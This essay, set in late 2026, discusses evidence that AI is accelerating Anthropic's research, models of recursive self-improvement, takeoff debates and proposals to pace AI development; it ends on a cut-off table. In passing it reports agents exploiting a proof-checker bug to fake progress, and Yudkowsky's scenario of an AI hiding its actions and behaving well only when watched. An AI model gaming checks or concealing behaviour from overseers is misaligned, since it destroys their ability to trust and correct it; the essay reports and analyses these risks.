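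Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures for their own productivity. In October they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast, double the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. But these figures came from informal emoji polls in the company's Slack, and METR regarded them as very weak evidence. People answered with little thought, and one person's speed is not the same as a company's.

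A standard formula from computing, Amdahl's law, shows how large the difference can be. If AI makes a fraction f of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times as fast. With s at 12 and f at one half, the answer is about 1.8. Even if AI did its half in no time at all, the job would only go twice as fast, because somebody would still have to wait for training runs and decide what to try next. The staff's twelvefold and METR's twofold estimates could both be true. Kwa, a METR employee giving a personal view with which some colleagues disagree, makes a related argument about code. Large increases in the amount of code written imply much smaller gains in research, since people also use cheap code to test ideas they would once have dropped.

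Both organisations already knew that staff surveys are weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised one that Anthropic used to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating R&D. METR said that the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but because of other evidence. The same caution applies to the Slack polls, although they suggest that AI is doing a great deal and the earlier survey was meant to show that it was doing little.

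### What outsiders cannot check

The terms of the assessment let Anthropic redact any non-public information, and let METR disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR submitted about 100 pages. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks and most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure.

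Bottlenecks determine whether the acceleration can continue. METR found no sign that a shortage of algorithmic ideas, compute or data would block further progress in the next 12 months. It also says that its view changed several times as it learned more details and that it isn't confident. Readers can't tell which details changed its view or how close it came to the opposite conclusion.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". That risk matters if the aim is to keep the whole industry from accelerating. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to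 double its pace.

According to Rodriguez, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris notes that METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence other than the test scores, which were only the part Anthropic let it publish. So critics such as Ord may be right about the graph without having addressed the stronger evidence, and METR's supporters are trusting evidence they haven't seen. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal. But the economist Karthik Tadepalli was able to test the claim on public data. He expected to cast doubt on it and ended up convinced.

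### The companies' own measures

Anthropic also publishes an index of the share of its AI research that Claude "leads", meaning it does the work from end to end under human supervision. Anthropic reports that this share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. The company used its own models to make the ratings, and the work Claude leads may be the easier part of the research.

According to thezvi, Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extended this series and projected that Claude would be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with the research plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year. The date depends on the assumed growth curve. If the share keeps gaining 25 percentage points every six months, it reaches 100% around February 2028. If the odds keep multiplying at their February-to-August rate, the share passes 90% in February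 2027. These projections are about a year apart but use the same two data points, which is a reason to wait for a third.

In its September 2026 post "Research acceleration", OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that can do well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction. It also published its agents' monthly success rates from January to July on real internal tasks of different lengths, which are more useful to outsiders. The technology writer Ramez Naam used these data that same month, before METR's report, to argue that AI's performance on real research tasks was roughly flat.

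Naam's November essay, written after the report, uses an update from OpenAI and similar data from Google. He calculates that AI systems succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is generous, because he adjusted it upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Estimates derived from the Epoch index and METR's time horizons are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Part of the gap arises because METR's task times were set by skilled programmers who weren't specialists in each task. A specialist might be up to ten times faster. That would still leave a factor of three or four, which Naam attributes to real work being messier than tasks that a program can mark.

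He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on benchmarks implied. This is the best public evidence against a rapid feedback loop. It contradicts METR less directly than it might seem to, because the data come from companies other than Anthropic and METR thinks most of Anthropic's speed-up comes from AI helping people. An assistant that fails at one in five 16-minute jobs can still let a researcher try many more ideas in a week. The data do make it less likely that companies will soon hand over whole research projects to AI, which the most dramatic forecasts require.

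### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for handling dangerous capabilities, contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that to meet it, Anthropic must observe or expect progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the cause must plausibly be the automation of AI R&D rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. By the time it reaches this threshold, the company plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development.

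In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had not yet accelerated its research by a factor of two. It was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless when the estimate is uncertain by half or more in either direction. Brinsa reports that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative.

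METR made this criticism in a second report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR wrote that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

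Ajeya Cotra judged from the public text that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. Her judgment is open to dispute because the policy compares today's pace with the fastest sustained earlier rate. If Anthropic's progress from March 2024 to October 2025 was unusually slow, METR's baseline is too low and the true multiple is smaller. But the policy also counts acceleration that the company expects, so a figure slightly below two and rising would be enough.

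McCandlish replied on the day of publication that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by an amount that was hard to determine. He promised a report within weeks on the pace of progress inside the company, where it stood in relation to the policy, and new safety measures. Cotra quotes one of Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing, in which the company said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Rodriguez reports that in the latest filing when she wrote, Anthropic said it had crossed the threshold and was evaluating the implications.

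On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next base model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for capabilities research. *Same Song, New Ticker*, on techtrenches.dev, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original start date. The same objection applies to the threshold, because Anthropic defines it, measures progress towards it and decides when to announce the result.

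### What forecasters made of it

Several specialists changed their forecasts. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. He said that he had been seriously wrong and that the report made him think superintelligence within one to two years was much more likely. Shlegeris now thinks there is about a one in three chance that a company builds superintelligence within the next year.

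Many readers compared the result with *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025. In the scenario, AI doubles the pace of research in early 2027, so Anthropic appears to be a few months ahead of it. But Naam finds that the scenario overstates the length of real research tasks AI can do by a factor of more than a hundred, and notes that the AI Futures Project has since updated its forecasts. Both comparisons could be accurate if AI assistance speeds up research well before AI can work alone.

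The shortest forecasts assume a feedback loop in which faster research produces better models, which repeatedly double the pace of research. In Cotra's words, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". METR's estimate covers only the first of these doublings. The later ones depend on how much each improvement in the models speeds up research, which one year's data from one company can't establish.

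### Why releases can look smooth

A company's public releases can stay on trend while its internal progress accelerates. Suppose progress inside a company doubles from 15 to 30 points a year, while the delay between finishing a model and releasing it grows by one day for every two days that pass. After twelve months, the company's best internal model has gained 30 points. The delay is six months longer, so the newest public model includes only the first half of that gain, or 15 points, and outsiders see the old trend continue. The company's lead over its public models has also grown by 15 points. If it released everything at once, the public would see that extra lead as a sudden jump equal to a year's progress at the old rate.

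This can happen without anyone intending it. Amodei has said that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026, and more careful testing will tend to lengthen such delays. Evaluators of public models are already having trouble keeping up. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update METR published on 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities most useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

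A public body that wants early warning of a change in the growth rate should therefore collect a second series of scores, for the best model inside each company, dated to the day the company's staff could first use the model. The companies could supply these scores in confidence, as long as independent evaluators, such as those Anthropic has agreed to embed, can check them. The body could then publish only two numbers each quarter, the rate of internal progress and the length of the delay before release.

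## Working out whether growth can stay exponential

Better data would show how fast AI is improving inside the companies, but not whether that rate could stay constant once AI does most of the research. Better AI speeds up progress by supplying more research labour, but progress slows as the easy discoveries run out. A simple model of these two effects shows what it would take for them to balance.

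### A simple model

Let S be the level of AI software, defined as the amount of research a given stock of chips can do. If S doubles, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers of the same quality. Let I be all the research work that people and machines have ever put into the software. The first assumption is

S = I^r

where r is the number of times software doubles when the accumulated work doubles once. A low r means that ideas are quickly getting harder to find.

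The second assumption is that AI does all the research. The work added each month then depends on how good the software is and how much compute, C, it runs on:

new work per month = a × S × C

where a is a constant.

Suppose first that C is fixed. If r is 0.5, the accumulated work has to quadruple for software to double, so each doubling needs four times as much new work as the last. There are twice as many researchers to do it, so it takes twice as long. In general, each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last and takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. At r = 1, the extra researchers offset the extra work, and every doubling takes equally long. At r = 2, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before.

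If the first doubling takes a month, after a year software is between 8 and 16 times as good at r = 0.5, and about 4,000 times as good at r = 1. At r = 2 growth is hyperbolic, and the formula reaches infinity in less than four months.

Now let compute grow at a constant rate g, and let s be the growth rate of software. New work is proportional to S × C, so it grows at the rate s + g. In the long run the accumulated total grows at that rate too, and software grows r times as fast as the total:

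s = r(s + g), so s = rg / (1 − r)

This has a sensible solution only if r is below 1.

| r | Work for each doubling, relative to the last | Time for each doubling, relative to the last (fixed compute) | Long-run software doublings per doubling of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 1.35 | 2.3 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 1.08 | 9 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | No steady rate |
| 1.4 | 1.6 | 0.82 | No steady rate |
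| 2 | 1.4 | 0.71 | No steady rate |

So compute growth determines the long-run pace only when r is below 1. When r is 1 or higher, steadily growing compute makes software improve faster and faster.

When r is below 1, growth also returns to its long-run rate after a disturbance. The gap between software's current doubling time and its long-run value halves every time compute doubles. If r is 0.7 and compute doubles every year, the long-run doubling time is about five months. If full automation starts with a burst in which software doubles every month, the doubling time lengthens to three months after a year and four after two. That is reassuring about the long run, but software would already have doubled about six times in the first year.

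When r is above 1, growth stays exponential only if somebody restrains it. At r = 2, they would have to cut the compute used for research by 29% every time software doubled. They would also have to keep measuring growth and adjusting the cuts, rather than follow a timetable fixed in advance, because any growth above the target would lead to still faster growth.

### What researchers know about r

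Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use the same definition of r in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Forethought is a research group that studies how the world might handle advanced AI. In the paper's illustration, AI systems each write one research paper a month. If successive doublings of efficiency need 2, 6 and 18 papers, they take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress fizzles out. If each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, it takes three quarters as long, and efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. r is about 0.6 in the first case and 1.7 in the second, and the model above gives the same durations.

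While people still do most of the research, one can estimate r by dividing the rate at which software improves by the rate at which research effort grows. For algorithms of all kinds, the median efficiency gain on large problems was 28% a year, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7% a year. This gives an r of 4, though Forethought warns against putting much weight on this estimate.

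The most careful estimate of r is Epoch AI's for image recognition, which is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI's central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for finding the best plan under constraints), 1.6 for how much data game-playing systems need, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

Forethought then raised the estimate to roughly 1 to 4, because these figures leave out improvements made after a model's initial training and most gains in what models can do at all. It lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 for a world in which the amount of hardware stops growing. Both adjustments are informed guesses, and the tipping point is in the middle of the final range. On this evidence, progress in software that improves itself on fixed hardware could slow down or keep accelerating.

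The recent acceleration does not settle whether growth can stay exponential. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, but this is compatible with any r, since adding AI labour speeds up research at first whether or not the gains later fade. If Imas and Garicano are right that spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration, it could have happened without a runaway loop. In the model with r below 1, raising the growth rate of compute raises the growth rate of software in proportion.

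*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on the route from human-level AI to superintelligence, estimates that computing power per dollar has grown 1.5-fold a year and spending on hardware 2.5-fold, so total compute has grown 3.75-fold a year. Better algorithms contribute about another factor of three, which brings the growth of "effective compute" to roughly tenfold a year, after the report rounds down. If AI did all the research and r were 0.7, compute growing 3.75-fold a year would eventually bring a 22-fold improvement in software each year. If spending levelled off and only the chips kept improving, software would eventually improve about 2.6-fold a year.

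S measures how much work the chips can do, so none of this yet forecasts capability. Adding more researchers of the same ability is different from having a more able one. Genewein and colleagues note that if each new capability requires exponentially more effective compute than the last, capabilities will grow only linearly. If capabilities grow in proportion to effective compute, they will grow exponentially. A government could therefore see the doubling time for software stay constant while the doubling time for the time horizon changes.

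### Experiments and training runs

The model treats research as thinking alone, but AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Suppose progress depends half on thinking, which better software multiplies, and half on experiments, which need the same compute however good the software is. New work then grows only with the square root of S, and each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1/2) times as long as the last. The tipping point moves from r = 1 to r = 2. With an r of 1.4, the figure for image recognition, each doubling would take 16% longer than the last instead of 18% less time.

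Forethought gives several reasons to think that experiments would hold research back less than this. More efficient software reduces the compute that experiments need. If someone found a way to train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments on that scale. Small experiments can also predict the results of large ones, as when OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Automated researchers could catch design flaws before running an experiment and stop it as soon as the answer was clear.

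Forethought also gives a good argument on the other side. In the past, researchers had bigger computers every year, and each new scale may have brought new easy ideas. If so, fixed hardware would end that supply, and past estimates of r would be too high. Nobody yet knows how much software progress depended on hardware growth.

Training also adds delay, because a leading model can take months to train however fast its designers think. Forethought expects this is more likely to postpone a runaway process than to prevent it, because developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, they could finish in a third of the time and still train a model with ten times as much effective compute.

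Toby Ord is more doubtful in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). His growth equation uses a different exponent, equal to 2 − 1/r in the notation used here, but the tipping point is 1 in both versions. His main objection is that such equations treat improvement as continuous, whereas a company has to finish one system before that system can help build the next. He calls the time each cycle takes the generation time.

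If the generation time can never fall below some minimum, only a limited number of generations fit into any period. Each adds a finite amount, so capability cannot become infinite on any date, however large the improvements are. A true runaway requires generation times to shrink so fast that their sum stays finite. Halving each time is fast enough, but generations of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, shrink too slowly, because their sum has no limit. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that companies could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero.

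He also considers it plausible that growth would be exponential while people do the research, then accelerate as AI takes over and the generation time falls. Once the generation time reached its minimum, growth would be exponential again at a much higher rate, until it reached some limit and levelled off. If each generation doubled capability and the generation time fell from twelve months to one, the doubling time would fall by the same amount and then stay constant. A policy that promised a constant doubling time would fail during the handover to AI, and afterwards people would face exponential growth at twelve times the original rate.

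A minimum generation time also makes smooth growth harder. If every model takes three months to build, but successive models bring 6, 12 and 24 months of progress at the old rate, each new model is a bigger jump than the last, even though the curve may look smooth on a graph. Ord suggests that governments might require developers to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training. These reports would usefully supplement figures on internal progress and release delays.

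He also warns against reading too much into any estimate of r. Whether growth runs away depends on the future course of the process, and a measurement covers only a short stretch of it. An r above 1 this year is some evidence for a runaway, but r could fall next year, and near the tipping point the measurements are too rough to show whether growth will run away.

### Data and feedback

Better algorithms still need data. Davidson argues in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that AI companies can overcome a shortage of data fairly quickly. In mathematics and programming it is easier to check an answer than to find one, so AI can generate problems, keep the solutions that pass, and train on those. Much more efficient learning must also be possible, since a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, using a tiny fraction of the data that self-driving cars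 need.

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, replies that much of the necessary data doesn't exist. Running a giant computing cluster or judging which experiments are promising takes experience that people have never written down. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated the job, Reed would expect months of recording before training could begin, and then a failed first attempt. He thinks such delays would add several years to the process. Peter McIntyre, who runs a company that builds practice environments for AI models, told Transformer that a shortage of human experts already limits his work.

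Reed's argument is strongest for chip production and weakest for software, where the companies employ the experts and programs can check many of the results. Software might therefore improve itself for quite a while before a lack of data slowed it. It would be less likely to make the whole economy grow at the same speed.

Genewein and colleagues expect limited data to slow progress but not necessarily stop it, because AI can also learn from simulations and from its own actions. They worry more that models may struggle to form concepts missing from their training data. A model trained only on science from the centuries before Newton would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity, since it would lack calculus and the idea of universal gravitation. If today's models have the same weakness, superintelligence would need new concepts that it could test only against the physical world, where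 chemical reactions and living organisms limit how fast experiments can run.

Self-improvement also needs a reliable way to tell which changes are improvements. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. The trick spread through the group, though some agents denounced it, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. In an automated research programme, the same trick would appear in the records as rapid progress. The company running the programme might then train its next model to be better at exploiting the checker.

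Research may not slow down just because it gets harder. Keeping chips improving at their historical rate now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Training that many people takes many years, but if effective compute grows tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many automated researchers at the same cost after about 15 months. Genewein and colleagues conclude that self-improvement could explode, taper off quickly or do anything in between, and that there is no historical precedent on which to base a forecast.

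### Christiano and Yudkowsky on sudden jumps

The growth model produces smooth curves because its equations are smooth. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to warn of an intelligence explosion, have long disagreed about whether real progress would be smooth. They discussed Christiano's essay *Takeoff Speeds* in an online chat that they later published (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Christiano thinks that before anyone has incredibly powerful AI, somebody will have very powerful AI that has already changed the world a great deal. He predicts that world output will double over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

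The case for his side rests on how technology develops in crowded fields. Most technologies combine many small inventions and work fairly well without some of them. A team that can build something good in a year can therefore usually build something slightly worse a little sooner, and when many teams compete, one of them does. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* gives the example of firearms, which were worse than crossbows at first and improved over centuries. Powered flight came more suddenly, partly because few people were working on it. Nuclear weapons came suddenly despite a huge effort, because a chain reaction either sustains itself or doesn't. Many people work on AI, so the question is whether intelligence has a threshold like the one for a chain reaction.

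Computers had improved exponentially with human engineers, but Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that "it would be really odd if it stayed exponential" once ever better computers did the engineers' work. He expected AI self-improvement to either peter out or explode, and thought anything in between would require exactly the right rate of diminishing returns.

With fixed compute, Yudkowsky is right under this model, because only r = 1 gives a steady exponential. But if compute grows exponentially, every r below 1 gives one, so steady exponential growth doesn't require a coincidence. This is the best reply to him, though it depends on compute growing at a steady rate. Spending cannot rise 2.5-fold every year forever, and if AI also speeds up the design and manufacture of chips, compute growth becomes part of the feedback loop.

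Yudkowsky's other argument is that continuous causes can have abrupt effects. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it could almost do so, but that was of little practical use. Similarly, an AI system has reason to wait until it can hide everything it is doing, so a small gain in ability, from hiding 95% to hiding all of it, could completely change its behaviour. He therefore expects the world economy to grow at its usual pace until superintelligence suddenly kills everyone.

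Automation itself can have this effect. Suppose AI does its share of research a hundred times as fast as people. By Amdahl's law, research as a whole goes about twice as fast when AI can do half the work, nine times as fast at 90%, 50 times as fast at 99%, and 100 times as fast when AI can do all of it. If the share of work AI can do rose steadily, progress would look undramatic for years and then accelerate very steeply.

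Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about what human evolution implies for AI. Yudkowsky argues that chimpanzees have nearly all of our brain's machinery but far less than a tenth of our effect on the world. Christiano answers that evolution wasn't trying to make chimpanzees useful, whereas companies are trying to make AI useful and will exploit every intermediate stage. Yudkowsky thinks this explains why AI might turn out differently but isn't evidence that it will. He thinks human evolution shows that a small change in design can bring a very broad gain in ability, and that AI developers could stumble on a similar change.

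Events since 2021 favour Christiano somewhat. AI that falls well short of superintelligence attracts enormous investment and already speeds up its developers' work. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* argues that AI that can speed up research a little should come before AI that can speed it up a great deal, so self-improvement is not in itself a reason to expect a jump. But this evidence predates any threshold of the kind Yudkowsky describes, and he claimed that the forerunners would have much less effect than people expect, not that there would be none. The two sides also largely agree that progress would be very fast once AI matched people at research, so there would be little time to react even if Christiano is right.

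### New algorithms and changes in behaviour

A new type of algorithm could break the trend even in a crowded field. Some of Yudkowsky's colleagues expect human-level AI to depend on ideas that nobody has had yet. Genewein and colleagues consider such shifts nearly impossible to predict. Any estimate of r comes from existing methods, so it may not apply to a new one. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, is a mild precedent because it broke the earlier trend.

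One reply is that breakthroughs matter less than people think. Most of the gains in algorithmic efficiency over the past decade came from many small changes, according to Genewein and colleagues, and the current approach may evolve through further additions instead of being replaced. New methods also tend to start out crude, as guns did, which gives others time to notice them. But a crude method can improve quickly when companies have huge stocks of chips to run it on. Reed doubts automated researchers would be good at inventing new approaches, which would make a breakthrough less likely or at least delay it. But Forethought thinks a shortage of compute might push them towards new approaches.

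Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, raises a different objection in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. He argues that even if usefulness rises steadily, models can go through phase changes after which the old safety measures stop working or no longer match the danger. He thinks the most important changes may lie ahead, and he expects safeguards to fail around when failure becomes most harmful, because greater capability causes both. He also thinks much would change once AI can work without a human supervisor, who until then limits its speed.

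OpenAI's answer is iterative deployment. Mowshowitz accepts this for now, provided companies use what they learn from each release to decide when to stop. He also agrees that AI will not go straight from being of little use to improving itself.

Warning signs could well appear before a phase change, but people might misread them. Yudkowsky imagines an early system that only partly understands its situation and avoids some of the actions its operators would object to, so they would probably conclude that it was well behaved. A later system that understood more might avoid the same actions only when someone was watching. Developers therefore need to test their safeguards again on every new model, even one whose capabilities are on trend.

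## Setting a pace without storing up a later jump

If better AI keeps shortening the time to the next improvement, growth will stay exponential only as long as somebody holds it back. A government that wanted to do this could limit the compute that companies use to train models or run experiments, the share of research they leave to AI, the size of each step in capability, or how soon one step may follow another. Some of these limits let chips and ideas pile up unused, which can cause a jump later.

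None of them would take away the AI people already have. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, points out that if companies stopped building more powerful AI tomorrow, everyone could keep using ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

### Limits on compute

Outsiders can observe training compute more easily than most other inputs to AI. A leading training run uses an enormous number of chips for months, and the data centres that house them need building permits and a lot of electricity. A cap on training compute might also slow research. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* that meaningful progress in algorithms tends to accompany access to compute. He regards new algorithms largely as discoveries researchers make while scaling up.

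A cap's main weakness is that software keeps getting more efficient, so the same chips achieve more each year. Suppose a government wants effective compute, which counts both chips and software efficiency, to grow no more than fourfold a year. If efficiency triples every year, companies can increase their physical compute by a third each year, but if it grows sixfold, they have to cut it by a third. The regulator would need a current estimate of efficiency, and the companies it is trying to restrain have the best data.

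Even yearly changes to a cap might come too late if fully automated research produced dramatically better systems within months on the same chips. Forethought considers such rapid progress possible.

A limit on compute for experiments would slow the search for better algorithms, which a cap on training runs mostly wouldn't. But only someone inside the company could check compliance, because the same chips can train models, serve customers and test ideas. An auditor could read each computing cluster's logs, but would have to judge whether each job was capabilities research, a safety test or work for a customer. Companies could also learn to run smaller experiments, with help from better algorithms.

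This limit could hold back safety research too. Pachocki says progress on alignment has generally been intertwined with progress in AI as a whole. One of his examples is chain-of-thought monitoring, in which developers read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. Nobody could do that until models learned to reason in writing. An exemption for safety work would help, but companies would have a strong incentive to label other experiments as safety work.

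### Limits on the share of research left to AI

Limiting how much of the research AI does would act directly on the feedback loop. By Amdahl's law, if people still had to do half of the research at human speed, it could go at most twice as fast as before, however good the models became. If people had to do only a tenth, the limit would be ten times as fast.

Such a limit would also help people keep track of AI development. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, warn that automated research could reduce human oversight as well as make dangers arrive sooner. BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"* reports Christiano's prediction that large parts of AI development will soon be "extremely hard" for humans to follow. People can't supervise work they can't follow, even if they are formally in charge of it.

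The share is hard to measure. Anthropic's index counts only work that Claude leads from end to end, but METR thinks most of the speed-up at Anthropic comes from AI helping people. A cap on AI-led work could therefore miss most of the acceleration. Companies could also evade it easily. If a researcher approved a hundred of an AI's proposals in an afternoon, the company could record them all as human decisions. An embedded evaluator might notice this, but a regulator who saw only the totals would not.

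### Limits on step size and waiting time

A limit on the size of each step comes closest to what Altman meant by "smoothly". Evaluators would test each new model against the last one and forbid any gain above a set amount. But developers don't know beforehand how big a step will be. Pachocki describes large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise OpenAI. A developer would therefore have to test the model repeatedly during training and stop when it reached the permitted level. Those tests would have to work on models that can increasingly tell when they are being tested. A size limit alone would also let developers take a small step every week.

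Waiting periods are easier to check because checking them requires only dates. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a powerful new model to help build its successor, much longer than the 14 days Anthropic is trying out. According to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*, the wait is meant to give researchers time to examine the model before it contributes to the next generation.

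A waiting period sets a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time. Suppose a company needs four months to build each generation and can't start until it is allowed to use the previous one. A 14-day wait makes each generation take about 12% longer, and a 90-day wait makes it take 75% longer. If AI then cuts the building time to one month, the 90-day wait makes each generation take four times as long. The rule therefore slows progress most when progress is fastest. The real effect would be smaller, since researchers could keep working with the older model while they waited. Companies might also respond by building fewer but bigger generations.

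The two limits work much better together. If each model may have at most R times the capability of the one before, and t months have to pass between models, the doubling time cannot be shorter than

t / log₂R

With a three-month interval and a maximum gain of 1.4 times, capability would take at least six months to double. It could quadruple every three months if only the interval applied, or double in a fortnight if only the size limit did. A government that wanted exponential growth at a chosen rate could write an interval and a size limit into law, but none of the main proposals of 2026 contains both.

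### The proposals of 2026

In June, Anthropic suggested "a global coordination mechanism" that could slow or pause AI development. It gave few details beyond a comparison with arms-control agreements on intermediate-range missiles. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he did not think the suggestion was a genuine call to slow down.

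In late July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", as Fortune (2026) reported. The letter also says that society "may need the option to buy time", in a passage reproduced by the blogger Reece (2026). The signatories asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop those tools. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not call for a stop or a pause. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thezvi strongly endorsed the request and said he would go somewhat further.

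Fist and Khan broke the letter's reasoning into three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be very risky, and that an option to slow down would be a good response. They were unsure of the first, since compute shortages or diminishing returns might keep progress at its current rate, but they could not rule out advances as large as Claude Mythos arriving every week or every day. They therefore recommended "low-regret" measures, which would do little harm if the risks turned out to be overblown, and left the detailed list to a second essay. They supported being able to slow down but did not yet choose a pace, and they argued that with good preparation, AI might advance faster and spread more widely than it does today.

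Pachocki went further on 6 September, writing that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He wants governments to turn the companies' own safety policies into mandatory bars that developers must clear before continuing, enforced by auditors, government agencies or international bodies. Until then, he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. He doesn't specify a rate or a date. He also gives the best argument against slowing down, which is that defenders will need powerful, aligned AI to secure computer systems and stop rogue agents.

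In his first essay, published later that month, Amodei proposed that independent evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", and that democratic governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent the time on alignment. Altman's reason for pacing was to give society time to prepare, which could require a much longer or shorter delay.

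Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned the idea into five principles for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists the terms:

- companies would assess the risks before they train advanced models or use them internally
- independent testers would examine the models, and the government could block unsafe ones
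- evaluators inside each company would have "employee-like access"
- companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a successor
- companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further

Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included everybody. thezvi also doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a reluctant company couldn't game.

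The AI Futures Project has proposed a much longer slowdown, which would delay superintelligence until 2040. Under a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, several companies in several countries would advance slowly and disclose everything except their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Thomas Larsen, one of the proposal's six authors, told Axios' *First look* that development would then take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". If the same exponential growth took ten years instead of one, a doubling time of four months would become 40 months.

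In three public lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November, Paul Christiano argued for slowing AI development immediately. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself. He said that if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, the chance of an AI takeover would be "something like a coin flip", though he stressed that any such number is a subjective opinion. He thinks the world may need to slow or stop development on its current path. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thezvi (2026) summarises his position as support for a pause in frontier algorithmic progress until security and alignment are ready.

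Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there was about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down, and "very little chance" of getting through the transition "in a way that looks smooth". In his second lecture he pointed to October's surge of AI results in mathematics, which he argued surpassed those of the previous decade, and asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he acknowledged machine learning is messier and needs more compute. But he saw no evidence that progress would slow by itself in the next four years.

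| Proposal | What it would limit | Aim |
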